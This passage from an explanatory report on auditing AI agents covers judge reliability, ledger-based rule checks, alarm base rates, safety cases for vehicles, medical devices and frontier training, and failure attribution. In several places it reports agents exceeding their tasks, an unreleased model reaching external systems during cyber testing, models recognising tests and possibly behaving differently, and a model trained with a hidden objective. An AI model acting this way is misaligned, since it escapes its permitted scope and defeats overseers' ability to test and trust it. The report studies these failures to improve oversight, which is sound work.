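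Judges are particularly weak on long runs. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they agreed well with people about local matters, such as whether a coding agent had read a forbidden file, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares judges with human reviewers on transaction agents in production, and separates missed defects that are visible in one turn from those that depend on earlier turns. Even on the simpler question of whether an agent operating a phone had completed its task, judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026).

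A judge's verdict may also depend on how the auditor words the rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a set of rules without changing their content reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation seen when a judge repeats its work. An auditor can test for this with little effort by wording each rule in two or three ways and examining the runs where the verdicts differ.

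### A record written before the rule exists

Judges also repeat a lot of work when new rules keep arriving. If a regulator issues a rule in March, the lender may want to check every run since the previous summer, and a judge would have to read them all again. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in *Write Once, Check Many*. One language model, the writer, reads each trace once and writes a short factual account of it, called a ledger. The writer isn't told which rules will be applied later and is instructed not to make judgements. When a rule arrives, a second model, the reader, checks the ledger against it without seeing the original trace.

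The researchers used 900 trajectories, 300 each from τ-bench, its successor τ²-bench, and SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for monitoring agents that may do more than their assigned task. Scripts computed the correct answers from the tool results, so the main comparisons did not depend on another judge. The 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-4-12B was both writer and reader. For comparison, the same model and a 31-billion-parameter version reread the full traces for each rule.

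Each reader gave every run a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen run that broke the rule scores higher than a randomly chosen run that kept it, with ties counting as half. If two violating runs score 8 and 5, and three compliant runs score 6, 2 and 1, the violating run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A reader that guessed would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1.

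On the four SHADE-Arena rules that required combining several facts, the ledger reader's AUC was 0.777. The larger model scored 0.713 from the full traces, and the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.706. Most of the ledger reader's advantage came from one rule, which forbade emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. On that rule, the ledger reader scored 0.840 and the larger model scored 0.630. The larger model was slightly ahead on two of the other three. A short account can therefore make some comparisons easier, but this result is weak evidence about rules that combine several facts in general.

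The ledger reader was also less sensitive to how rules were worded. When the researchers rewrote rules without naming specific tools, its AUC changed by less than 0.02 on all three benchmarks. On τ²-bench, the AUC of the same model reading full traces fell from 0.971 to 0.816. This matters because laws and company procedures seldom mention tools by name.

The number of tokens a ledger saves depends on the number of checks. Writing a ledger for a SHADE-Arena run took about 32,000 tokens, and each later check took about 2,100, compared with 30,000 for rereading the run. A single check therefore uses more tokens with a ledger, about 34,000, but two checks use about 36,000 instead of 60,000. For eight checks, the ledger used about a fifth as many tokens as rereading. On τ²-bench, where the traces are much shorter, it took three checks to make up for the tokens used to write the ledger. These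 figures assume that the rules arrive separately. An auditor who already has all her rules can check them in one request, which removes most of the saving.

For rules about a single action, a simple script sometimes did better than the ledger. Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a script that listed each tool call with its details, such as addresses and amounts. On τ-bench's single-action rules, the script scored 0.963 against the ledger's 0.938 and used less than a quarter of the tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because in half of those runs it had access to tool calls that the writer could not see. On τ-bench's combined rules, the script scored 0.496, no better than guessing. On SHADE-Arena, whose logs omit the details that the agent supplied to its tools, the script did worse than the ledger even on single-action rules.

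Ledgers also lose evidence. When agents operated a computer directly, much of the relevant evidence was in long files and command outputs, and the ledger reader scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the same model reading full traces. It also did worse on two rules about message content. In τ²-bench, where customers can change some settings themselves, the ledgers often omitted who had acted. In 14 compliant runs, the customer switched roaming on or off, and the ledger included the change but not who made it. The reader wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of these runs.

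If the ledger omits a fact, every later check will miss it, so the researchers advise organisations to keep the original traces. They did not test agents that try to make the writer leave something out of the ledger.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

The AUC doesn't depend on how common violations are, so an auditor can't infer from it what share of her alarms will be correct. Suppose the lender has 10,000 runs, and 1% of them break a rule. A checker detects 90% of the violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of the compliant runs.

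| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Kept the rule | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **585** | **9,415** | **10,000** |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. Compliant cases far outnumber violations, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Published tests can hide this because violations are usually much more common in them than in ordinary work. The ledger reader caught 60% of violations of SHADE-Arena's combined rules at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If those rates held for the lender, about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

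A person should therefore read each flagged run before anyone treats it as a breach. At ten minutes a run, a reviewer could read the 585 flagged runs in about 98 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000.

The lender could pass the flagged runs to a second checker first. If that checker had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 violations and about 25 false alarms would remain, and 77% of the alarms would be correct. But different checkers often make the same mistakes. In the tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, every system's most confident false alarms on the email rule came from runs in which the agent had emailed contacts by name instead of by address.

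Reviewers also need to look at runs that raised no alarm. Ten violations remain among those 9,415, and a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 72% of the time. If reviewers found nothing in the sample, the rate of missed violations could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or about 94 runs. The auditor can improve her chances by sampling more heavily where a breach would do the most harm, or where the suspicion score was just below the threshold. But she should keep some of the sample random so that she can estimate how many violations the checker misses.

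Finally, the lender shouldn't report its alarm rate as its violation rate. Here 5.85% of runs raised an alarm, nearly six times the true figure. If the auditor knows the checker's error rates, she can correct for them:

violation rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change this estimate substantially. If the false-alarm rate were really 5.5%, the same alarms would imply a violation rate of about 0.4%. The auditor should measure the error rates on the lender's own runs, using human verdicts as the reference, before relying on the correction.

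### What a finding of breach must include

Suppose the auditor concludes that the company's agent paid invoice B without approval. The company might reply that a manager approved it by telephone, or that invoice B was the second instalment of invoice A. The company can make those arguments only if it knows what the auditor counted as approval and where she looked for it.

Her finding should therefore quote the rule in force on the day of the payment and explain how she interpreted it. If she used a formula, she should provide it and the list that matches log entries to terms such as "approve". She should identify the original entries she relied on and say what evidence would have satisfied the rule. The company could then repeat the check or show that she had miscategorized an entry.

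She should also distinguish between evidence that nobody approved the payment and a lack of evidence that somebody did. *Proof of Execution* similarly treats an unrecorded change as a failure of the record, not as a breach. A missing entry is strong evidence that something went wrong if the company's system cannot make a payment without a logged approval. It is much weaker evidence if managers often approve payments by telephone, though the company may have broken a separate duty to keep records.

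When a finding began with a model judge, the company needs the judge's exact version and instructions, the passages it relied on, and its error rates for that kind of rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* proposes a standard "Judge Card" for reporting a judge's reliability. The judge's written explanation is not enough, since it is only another model's stated reasoning. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend that a person review the original trajectory before any decision with serious consequences. The company should be able to read that trajectory too.

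If the auditor claims that the lending agent asks self-employed applicants for unnecessary documents, the lender must be able to see which applications she compared and how she decided they were similar. The lender might then show that the other applicants had already supplied equivalent documents.

In the carpenter's case, she should keep the facts separate from her reading of the rule. The lender could accept that his complete file never reached a loan officer and still deny that this was a refusal. Even if it won that argument, the same facts could support a finding under a rule about delay.

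## Validating safety before and during deployment

A finding of breach concerns a past run, but before the lender gives its agent more applications, somebody has to judge how it will treat future applicants. Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended use. Most of that evidence comes from past runs, which support weaker conclusions than their pass rates suggest.

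### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the lender tries its agent on 1,000 test applications and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the tests, the auditor sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure is about 0.3%, so a lender with 10,000 applications a year could still have about 30 failures.

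Showing that a disaster is rare enough can take more testing than is practical. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the US death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

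The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a checker catches only 60% of violations, as the ledger reader did on SHADE-Arena's combined rules, and raises no alarm in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/600, or 0.5%.

Success rates for single steps are easy to overrate. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90).

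| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The auditor should therefore ask whether the lender tested individual steps or whole runs. If 1,000 tests of individual steps produce no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% per step, which would cause errors in up to 26% of 100-step runs. If the lender instead tests 1,000 whole runs of that length and finds no errors, the 0.3% limit applies to the share of runs with errors.

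The multiplication in the table assumes that one error neither causes nor prevents another. An agent that checks its work may correct its mistakes, in which case the table overstates the chance of failure. An agent that loses track of a booking early on may get every later step wrong. In the carpenter's case, every step was permitted and reasonable, so a tester who scored the steps separately would have predicted success.

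Test runs are often not independent either. If the 1,000 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, the auditor learns a good deal about those tasks. But as evidence about tasks the lender didn't include, the runs count more like 50 than 1,000, and the bound rises to about 6%. Failures in service can also happen together. If the lender's mail server goes down, a hundred applicants may miss a request on the same day. The statistics are even less relevant to attacks, because an attacker searches for an input that works and uses it repeatedly, rather than drawing inputs at random.

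Finally, the bound applies only to the system that the lender tested. If the provider replaces the model, the 1,000 runs are evidence only about the old one. Changing the instructions can matter just as much. The AI Security Institute found that clearer instructions about internet access nearly stopped GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets. New tools can also make errors more serious. If the agent gains a payment tool, an error that used to result in a badly worded message can result in a payment.

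Strictly, the lender should restart its count from zero after each change. Most organisations lack the resources to do this and rerun a smaller set of tests instead. That is defensible if somebody can explain why the change shouldn't affect the rest of the agent's behaviour, which requires some understanding of how the agent works.

### What an explanation adds to a pass rate

An agent can pass its tests for a reason that holds only in those tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. More tests on the original kind of level would have raised confidence in the agent without revealing that it had learned to run to the right.

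The lending agent could pass its tests in a similar way. Suppose it makes four requests, the first on day 2, and waits a week after each reply before making the next. If every reply takes r days, the last one arrives on day

2 + 4r + (3 × 7) = 23 + 4r

If the lender's test applicants all reply in three days, the last document arrives on day 35 and no application lapses. If they take ten days, it arrives on day 63, three days too late. The carpenter took eight, thirteen and ten days to send his first three replies.

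If the tester has an accurate explanation of how the agent works (it makes one request at a time, waits a week and doesn't know the deadline), she can predict failures when replies take more than about nine days. She then knows which untested applicants matter most. She can also check the explanation easily by simulating some applicants who take eight days to reply and others who take ten. If the second group's applications don't lapse, the explanation is wrong.

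A sceptic could reasonably object that a tester could have found the same limit by varying the reply times, without any explanation. Nobody seems to have shown that explanations help auditors predict an agent's safety better than the same effort spent on further tests. A fair comparison would give one group of auditors explanations and another an equal budget for testing, and then compare how well each group forecast later failures.

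Existing experiments address the question indirectly, and some of the evidence supports the sceptic. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that several popular explanation methods were poor at revealing that an image classifier relied on an irrelevant cue, unless the user already knew which cue to look for. Some of the methods also suggested such a cue when the model wasn't using one. The rankings that Nashed and colleagues collected measured only preference, but Dan and Ofra Amir, who devised HIGHLIGHTS, tested people's judgement. In their 2018 study of Pac-Man agents, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries were better at telling which of two agents was stronger than people who saw other selections of clips. However, the agents' average scores would have identified the stronger one without any clips.

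*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. This suggests that closer inspection can reveal something that ordinary questioning misses. However, the exercise doesn't isolate the contribution of explanations, because the successful teams also had the training data. It also involved only one model with one planted fault.

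On this evidence, an auditor should use explanations to decide what to test, then judge from the test results whether the system is safe enough. She shouldn't accept a persuasive explanation in place of a test that the lender could have run.

### The safety case for an automated vehicle

Regulators of automated driving have gone furthest in combining validation before and during deployment. Their main instrument is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. The University of York has published a method for building them for autonomous systems, and warns in its guidance that this is particularly hard in complex, changing environments.

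A safety case starts from a claim and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. A manufacturer might claim that after a collision its car will not make anyone's injuries worse. It would argue that the car recognises each type of impact and stays where it is if a person may be underneath. As evidence, it might offer simulated impacts from every direction, track tests with dummies and records of minor collisions on the road. Unlike a pass rate, this argument has specific steps that a reviewer can challenge. For example, she could ask what happens if the car misjudges the impact, which was the fault behind the Cruise crash.

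Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The manufacturer of an automated car has a similar temptation to assume the car is safe, since it writes the safety case and wants to sell the car.

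### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first international regulation of its kind. It has two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties.

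UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation cannot take effect if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the other treaty, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no direct legal force. Each country decides whether to write it into national law, and a country that concludes it can't must tell the forum why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text as law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).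 US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN text sets no numerical thresholds for performance. NHTSA is considering its own guidance, which could include a chapter on the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The lack of thresholds was deliberate. According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The January draft, quoted by Sidley, requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Nobody can verify such a requirement by counting miles, for the reason Kalra and Paddock gave, so the manufacturer has to argue that its system meets it.

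The manufacturer must first describe the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. These include the types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The safety case has to hold within those limits. A lender could do the same. If it had to write down that its agent works for applicants who reply to each request within nine days, somebody would probably notice the problem before the agent was deployed. But a language-model agent has to cope with anything an applicant might write, which is much harder to describe than a speed limit.

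#### Tests in simulation, on a track and on the road

Evidence for the safety case comes from virtual, track and real-world tests. In a scenario test, the engineer sets up a situation and varies its details. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of the car. A car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. From 30 km/h, it would stop in about 9 metres.

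If the engineer starts the scenario when the pedestrian appears, with the car already travelling at 50 km/h, braking cannot prevent the collision. The draft rules require the system to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, so a car that brakes hard might pass. If the engineer starts the scenario five seconds earlier, she can see that the car did not slow down as it passed a van that hid the pavement. A test that starts too late will miss that decision, which is the one that mattered.

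Simulation lets the engineer try thousands of speeds, distances and lighting conditions, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. A simulator that overestimates tyre grip will pass cars that would hit the dummy on a wet track. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). An obvious way to do this is to compare some simulated results with track tests of the same scenario. Tests on public roads add situations that nobody thought to simulate, although a dangerous one may take a very long time to occur.

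Simulating customers for a language-model agent raises the same problem. In the lender's tests, someone had set the simulated applicants to reply in three days, although the lender had records of how long real applicants take. An auditor could have asked why the lender hadn't used those records.

#### Auditing the organisation and monitoring the cars

The rules also require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles leave service. This system must undergo periodic internal and external audits. The auditor examines the organisation rather than the car, and might check who can stop a release, whether engineers' warnings reach that person, and whether anyone reopens the safety case when a test contradicts it. These audits matter because the approval authority can't repeat all the manufacturer's tests and has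 to rely on the manufacturer's own records. Under the draft, authorities may demand demonstrations or further tests if they doubt a claim.

After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and revise its list of hazards based on what it learns. The guidance accompanying the rules provides reporting templates and thresholds for the most serious occurrences. A large fleet can drive more miles than any test programme could, so monitoring can eventually provide evidence about rare crashes. But collecting this evidence exposes the public to the risk, and miles driven before a software update are weaker evidence about the updated cars.

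Monitoring is harder when a run takes a long time to go wrong. If the lender updates its agent every month, no single version handles a 60-day application from start to finish. The lender could watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a complete file that hasn't reached a loan officer after a week.

#### What the manufacturer has to explain

Most of the explanation in this regime concerns the system in general, such as the safety case, which sets out why the manufacturer believes the car will be safe. The manufacturer must also investigate when something goes wrong. The draft requires the car to store safety-related data in a standard format that others can retrieve, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. Sidley's account mentions no duty to explain why the car made a particular manoeuvre, or to show that an explanation is faithful to how the software works.

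The EU's earlier approval rules for fully automated vehicles give a reason for requiring documentation as well as tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that the manufacturer must show that the car is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that can choose among dozens of tools.

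It is too early to know whether the UN approach prevents crashes, since Regulation No. 185 isn't in force. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum also plans at least two rounds of amendments to it, with interim drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

### Medical devices and changes planned in advance

US medical-device law deals more directly with systems that change after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the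 FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

The easiest case is a classifier that looks for signs of disease in scans. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version if, on a fixed test set, it detects at least as many cases as the old one with no more false alarms. Each scan is a separate test, so the two versions are easy to compare.

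A change control plan can also cover a device whose next action depends on its earlier ones, such as the automated insulin dosing controllers that the FDA has authorised. The right dose depends on the patient's current glucose level and on how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. A plan for a new version could therefore require the manufacturer to test whole sequences of doses by simulating several weeks of dosing for many kinds of patient. The manufacturer would have to show that glucose stays within the safe range at least as often as with the previous version and falls dangerously low no more often.

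This works because the controller has few possible actions, a measurable state and an agreed measure of success. By contrast, an agent that arranges hospital discharges orders tests, messages patients and books transport, and a new language model might change the order of those actions in ways nobody could list beforehand. The manufacturer could still fix the agent's tools and permissions in the plan and specify tests on complete discharges, with limits on particular kinds of failure. The plan would then describe the outcomes the new version has to achieve, but very little of how it will behave.

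An agent's memory can also change its behaviour without a new release. If the discharge agent saves notes from one patient's case and uses them in the next, its behaviour may drift for months while the software version stays the same. A change control plan need not cover adaptation within a single run, but for an agent that keeps such notes it should specify which information may carry over between patients and when accumulated notes count as a change that requires new tests.

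### Safety cases for frontier training

The main safety decision about a car or a medical device comes before the product reaches the public, but the most capable AI agents can cause harm before that point. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

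The proposal places the safety case at the right point, because an agent that uses tools during training can already affect outside systems. But such a case would be difficult to write. Training changes the model, so a test of last week's version is evidence about a less capable model. The developer also can't wait for 1,000 clean runs of the current version, because training will have replaced it by then.

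The argument would therefore have to rest largely on containment. A developer might claim that no agent in the training run can reach an outside system, and support this with network restrictions, the results of deliberate attempts to break out, and an alarm that stops the run. Such evidence is easier to examine than a model's intentions, but a barrier that held against one version may not hold against a more capable one. A safety case based on reading the model's reasoning, like the one Schulz proposed, would have the same weakness. The developer should state in advance which gains in capability would invalidate the case, and if they occur, stop the run until someone has reviewed the case.

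The value of requiring a safety case would also depend heavily on who reviews it. Vehicle authorities can demand audits and order tests. If an AI developer both wrote and approved its own safety case, the requirement would add little to a decision the company already makes. The developer might also start from the conclusion that its system is safe, a problem identified in the Nimrod review.

### When a model recognises the test

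All of these regimes assume that a system behaves in tests much as it does in service. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption by installing software in its diesel cars that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

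A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real-world use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Newer models may well recognise tests better, so these figures are not grounds for confidence about agents in 2026.

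A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, and the researchers had asked the models to look for tests. But if behaviour does differ, the upper bound given by the rule of three can be too low. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the runs that it takes to be real and never in those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 test runs, the tester should expect only two failures and has about a 13% chance of seeing none. If she sees none, she would report an upper bound of 0.3%, although the agent's true rate in service is 2%. Only the 100 unrecognised runs are evidence of how it behaves in service, and they give an upper bound of 3%.

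She can't easily pick out those 100 runs, because an agent can conclude it is being tested without writing that down. Recognizing a test can also distort the result in the other direction, if a model attacks only because it thinks the targets are fake, as GPT-6 Astra may have done.

Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by using records of real work, with realistic names, dates and clutter. They can also take the same measurement in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did. If the lending agent asks test applicants for an average of two documents and similar real applicants for four, the auditor should distrust the lender's test results, even if the agent never recognised a test.

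## Tracing a failure to a step and to a responsible party

When an agent that passed its tests causes harm after deployment, an investigator has to find out which step led to the harm, what caused the agent to take that step, and who is responsible for it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Suppose a company's agent pays a €4,000 invoice into a stranger's account, and the bank can't recover the money. At step 3 the agent looked up the supplier's bank details, which were wrong. At step 4 it paid without asking the supplier to confirm them. A confirmation would have exposed the error, so step 4 was the decisive step.

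The model did nothing unusual at step 4. A software firm had set the agent up to confirm only payments above €5,000, and an employee had mistyped the account number a month earlier. The instruction and the incorrect data together caused the failure. In other cases the source might be the model, a faulty tool, a message from another agent or a person's approval. The investigator can often separate these possible causes by counterfactual replay, changing one at a time.

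The company still owes the supplier €4,000, because paying a stranger doesn't settle a debt. The supplier's lawyer can establish that without the execution trace. If the company wants the software firm to share the loss, it will have to show which step failed and why.

### How well software can find the step

Research on automated failure attribution mostly tries to identify the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on a question, for instance by searching websites and comparing what they find. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. People designed the other, Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130 steps.

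Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels, depending on the expert, and settled those cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agent and step, using three methods. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the results from runs in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the original question and runs in which it wasn't.

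| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, short logs | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Repeated halving | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. On short logs, even the best method was barely better than random guessing at identifying the step. On the longest logs, all three methods had step accuracy close to zero.

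Naming the agent is also easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because one agent may act many times in a run. The lending agent works alone, so naming it would always be correct but give the auditor no information.

The methods are more useful to an auditor who only wants to know where to start reading. When GPT-4o read the whole log from Magentic-One, it chose a step within five of the labelled one 43% of the time. Over many runs, all three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A company could use that result to decide what to repair first, but the result would be poor evidence in a dispute about one customer.

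Who&When labels one decisive mistake per run, whereas the task in *TRAIL* (2025) is to find every error. TRAIL contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, nearly six per trace on average, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Each label gives the error's location, category, evidence and impact. A full list like this is closer to what an auditor needs when several things went wrong, but it is also harder to produce. The best model at the benchmark's release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% when it had to get both the location and the category right.

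Newer methods do better by tracing the dependencies between steps. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 46.0% of Who&When's short logs and 29.1% of Magentic-One's logs, and the right agent in 68.0% and 73.0%, respectively. Without the dependency search, Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 38.8% and 18.9%. When FALAT missed, it usually chose a step near the labelled one.

*DeFA* (2026) uses a similar graph of how an error spreads. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* uses a language model to assess whether a correct alternative was available at each of these steps and whether it would have prevented the failure. The model selects step 16, as the human experts did.

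*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model first writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. The software then tests each step against them, and a judge reads the list of results instead of the raw trace. This list is more useful to an auditor than a bare step number because she could check it herself.

An auditor could reasonably use any of these systems to choose which steps to replay. Their answers need further evidence before they go in a finding, because even FALAT picks the wrong step about 70% of the time on long logs.

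### A disputed definition of the decisive step

Part of the difficulty is that experts can disagree about the right answer. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected.

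In the carpenter's case, four delays together used up the 60 days. The agent could have saved the application on day 2 by asking for the tax returns and the accountant's letter together, or on day 37 or day 54 by sending the file to a loan officer. The rule selects day 2 only because it came first. The agent's request that day was for a document that the lender's form required. Most people would find the day 37 request for client contracts harder to excuse, because the file was complete by then.

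The definition has a different problem when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose an agent has to send a contract to a client, but it attaches an old version at step 3 and enters the wrong address at step 8. If an investigator corrects only the attachment, the right contract still goes to the wrong person, and if she corrects only the address, the client gets the old version. The run fails either way, so neither mistake is decisive under the definition.

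Zhang and colleagues avoid that result by assuming that everything after the corrected step goes right. Correcting step 3 then makes the run succeed, because the address is right too, but correcting step 8 does not, because the old attachment is already in place. If one supplier built the component that chose the attachment and another built the address lookup, the first supplier would be responsible for the whole failure under this definition.

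Actual replay may give yet another result, because the agent continues on its own after the correction and might enter the wrong address again in, say, 14 of 20 reruns. The investigator would then conclude that correcting the attachment raises the chance of success from zero to 30%.

Other researchers make different choices. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, even if correcting it would not have saved the run. *DeFA* selects the step that explains the failure most directly, which for the carpenter might well be day 37. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* looks for the point at which the failure became inevitable, which directs attention to the last chance to prevent it. The responsibility measure of Nashed and colleagues would assign each mistake half the responsibility for the contract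 failure.

A developer looking for something to repair can use any of these definitions, but in a dispute over money, the choice can decide who pays. The auditor should therefore state her definition before she applies it and report every step that would have qualified. Because more than one step can qualify, the benchmarks' scores also need careful reading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous, and a method that disagrees with a label may have found another genuine cause.

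### The Tempe crash

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board published one of the fullest reconstructions of an automated system's decisions. It covered a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The automated system was driving at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. Investigators recovered what the system had perceived and predicted.

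| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Stay out of the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stay still, or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
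| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian in time but never predicted that she would cross. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. An auditor who checked the classifications one at a time would find several errors but could miss the design choice that made them so dangerous. Uber had also not designed the system to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk.

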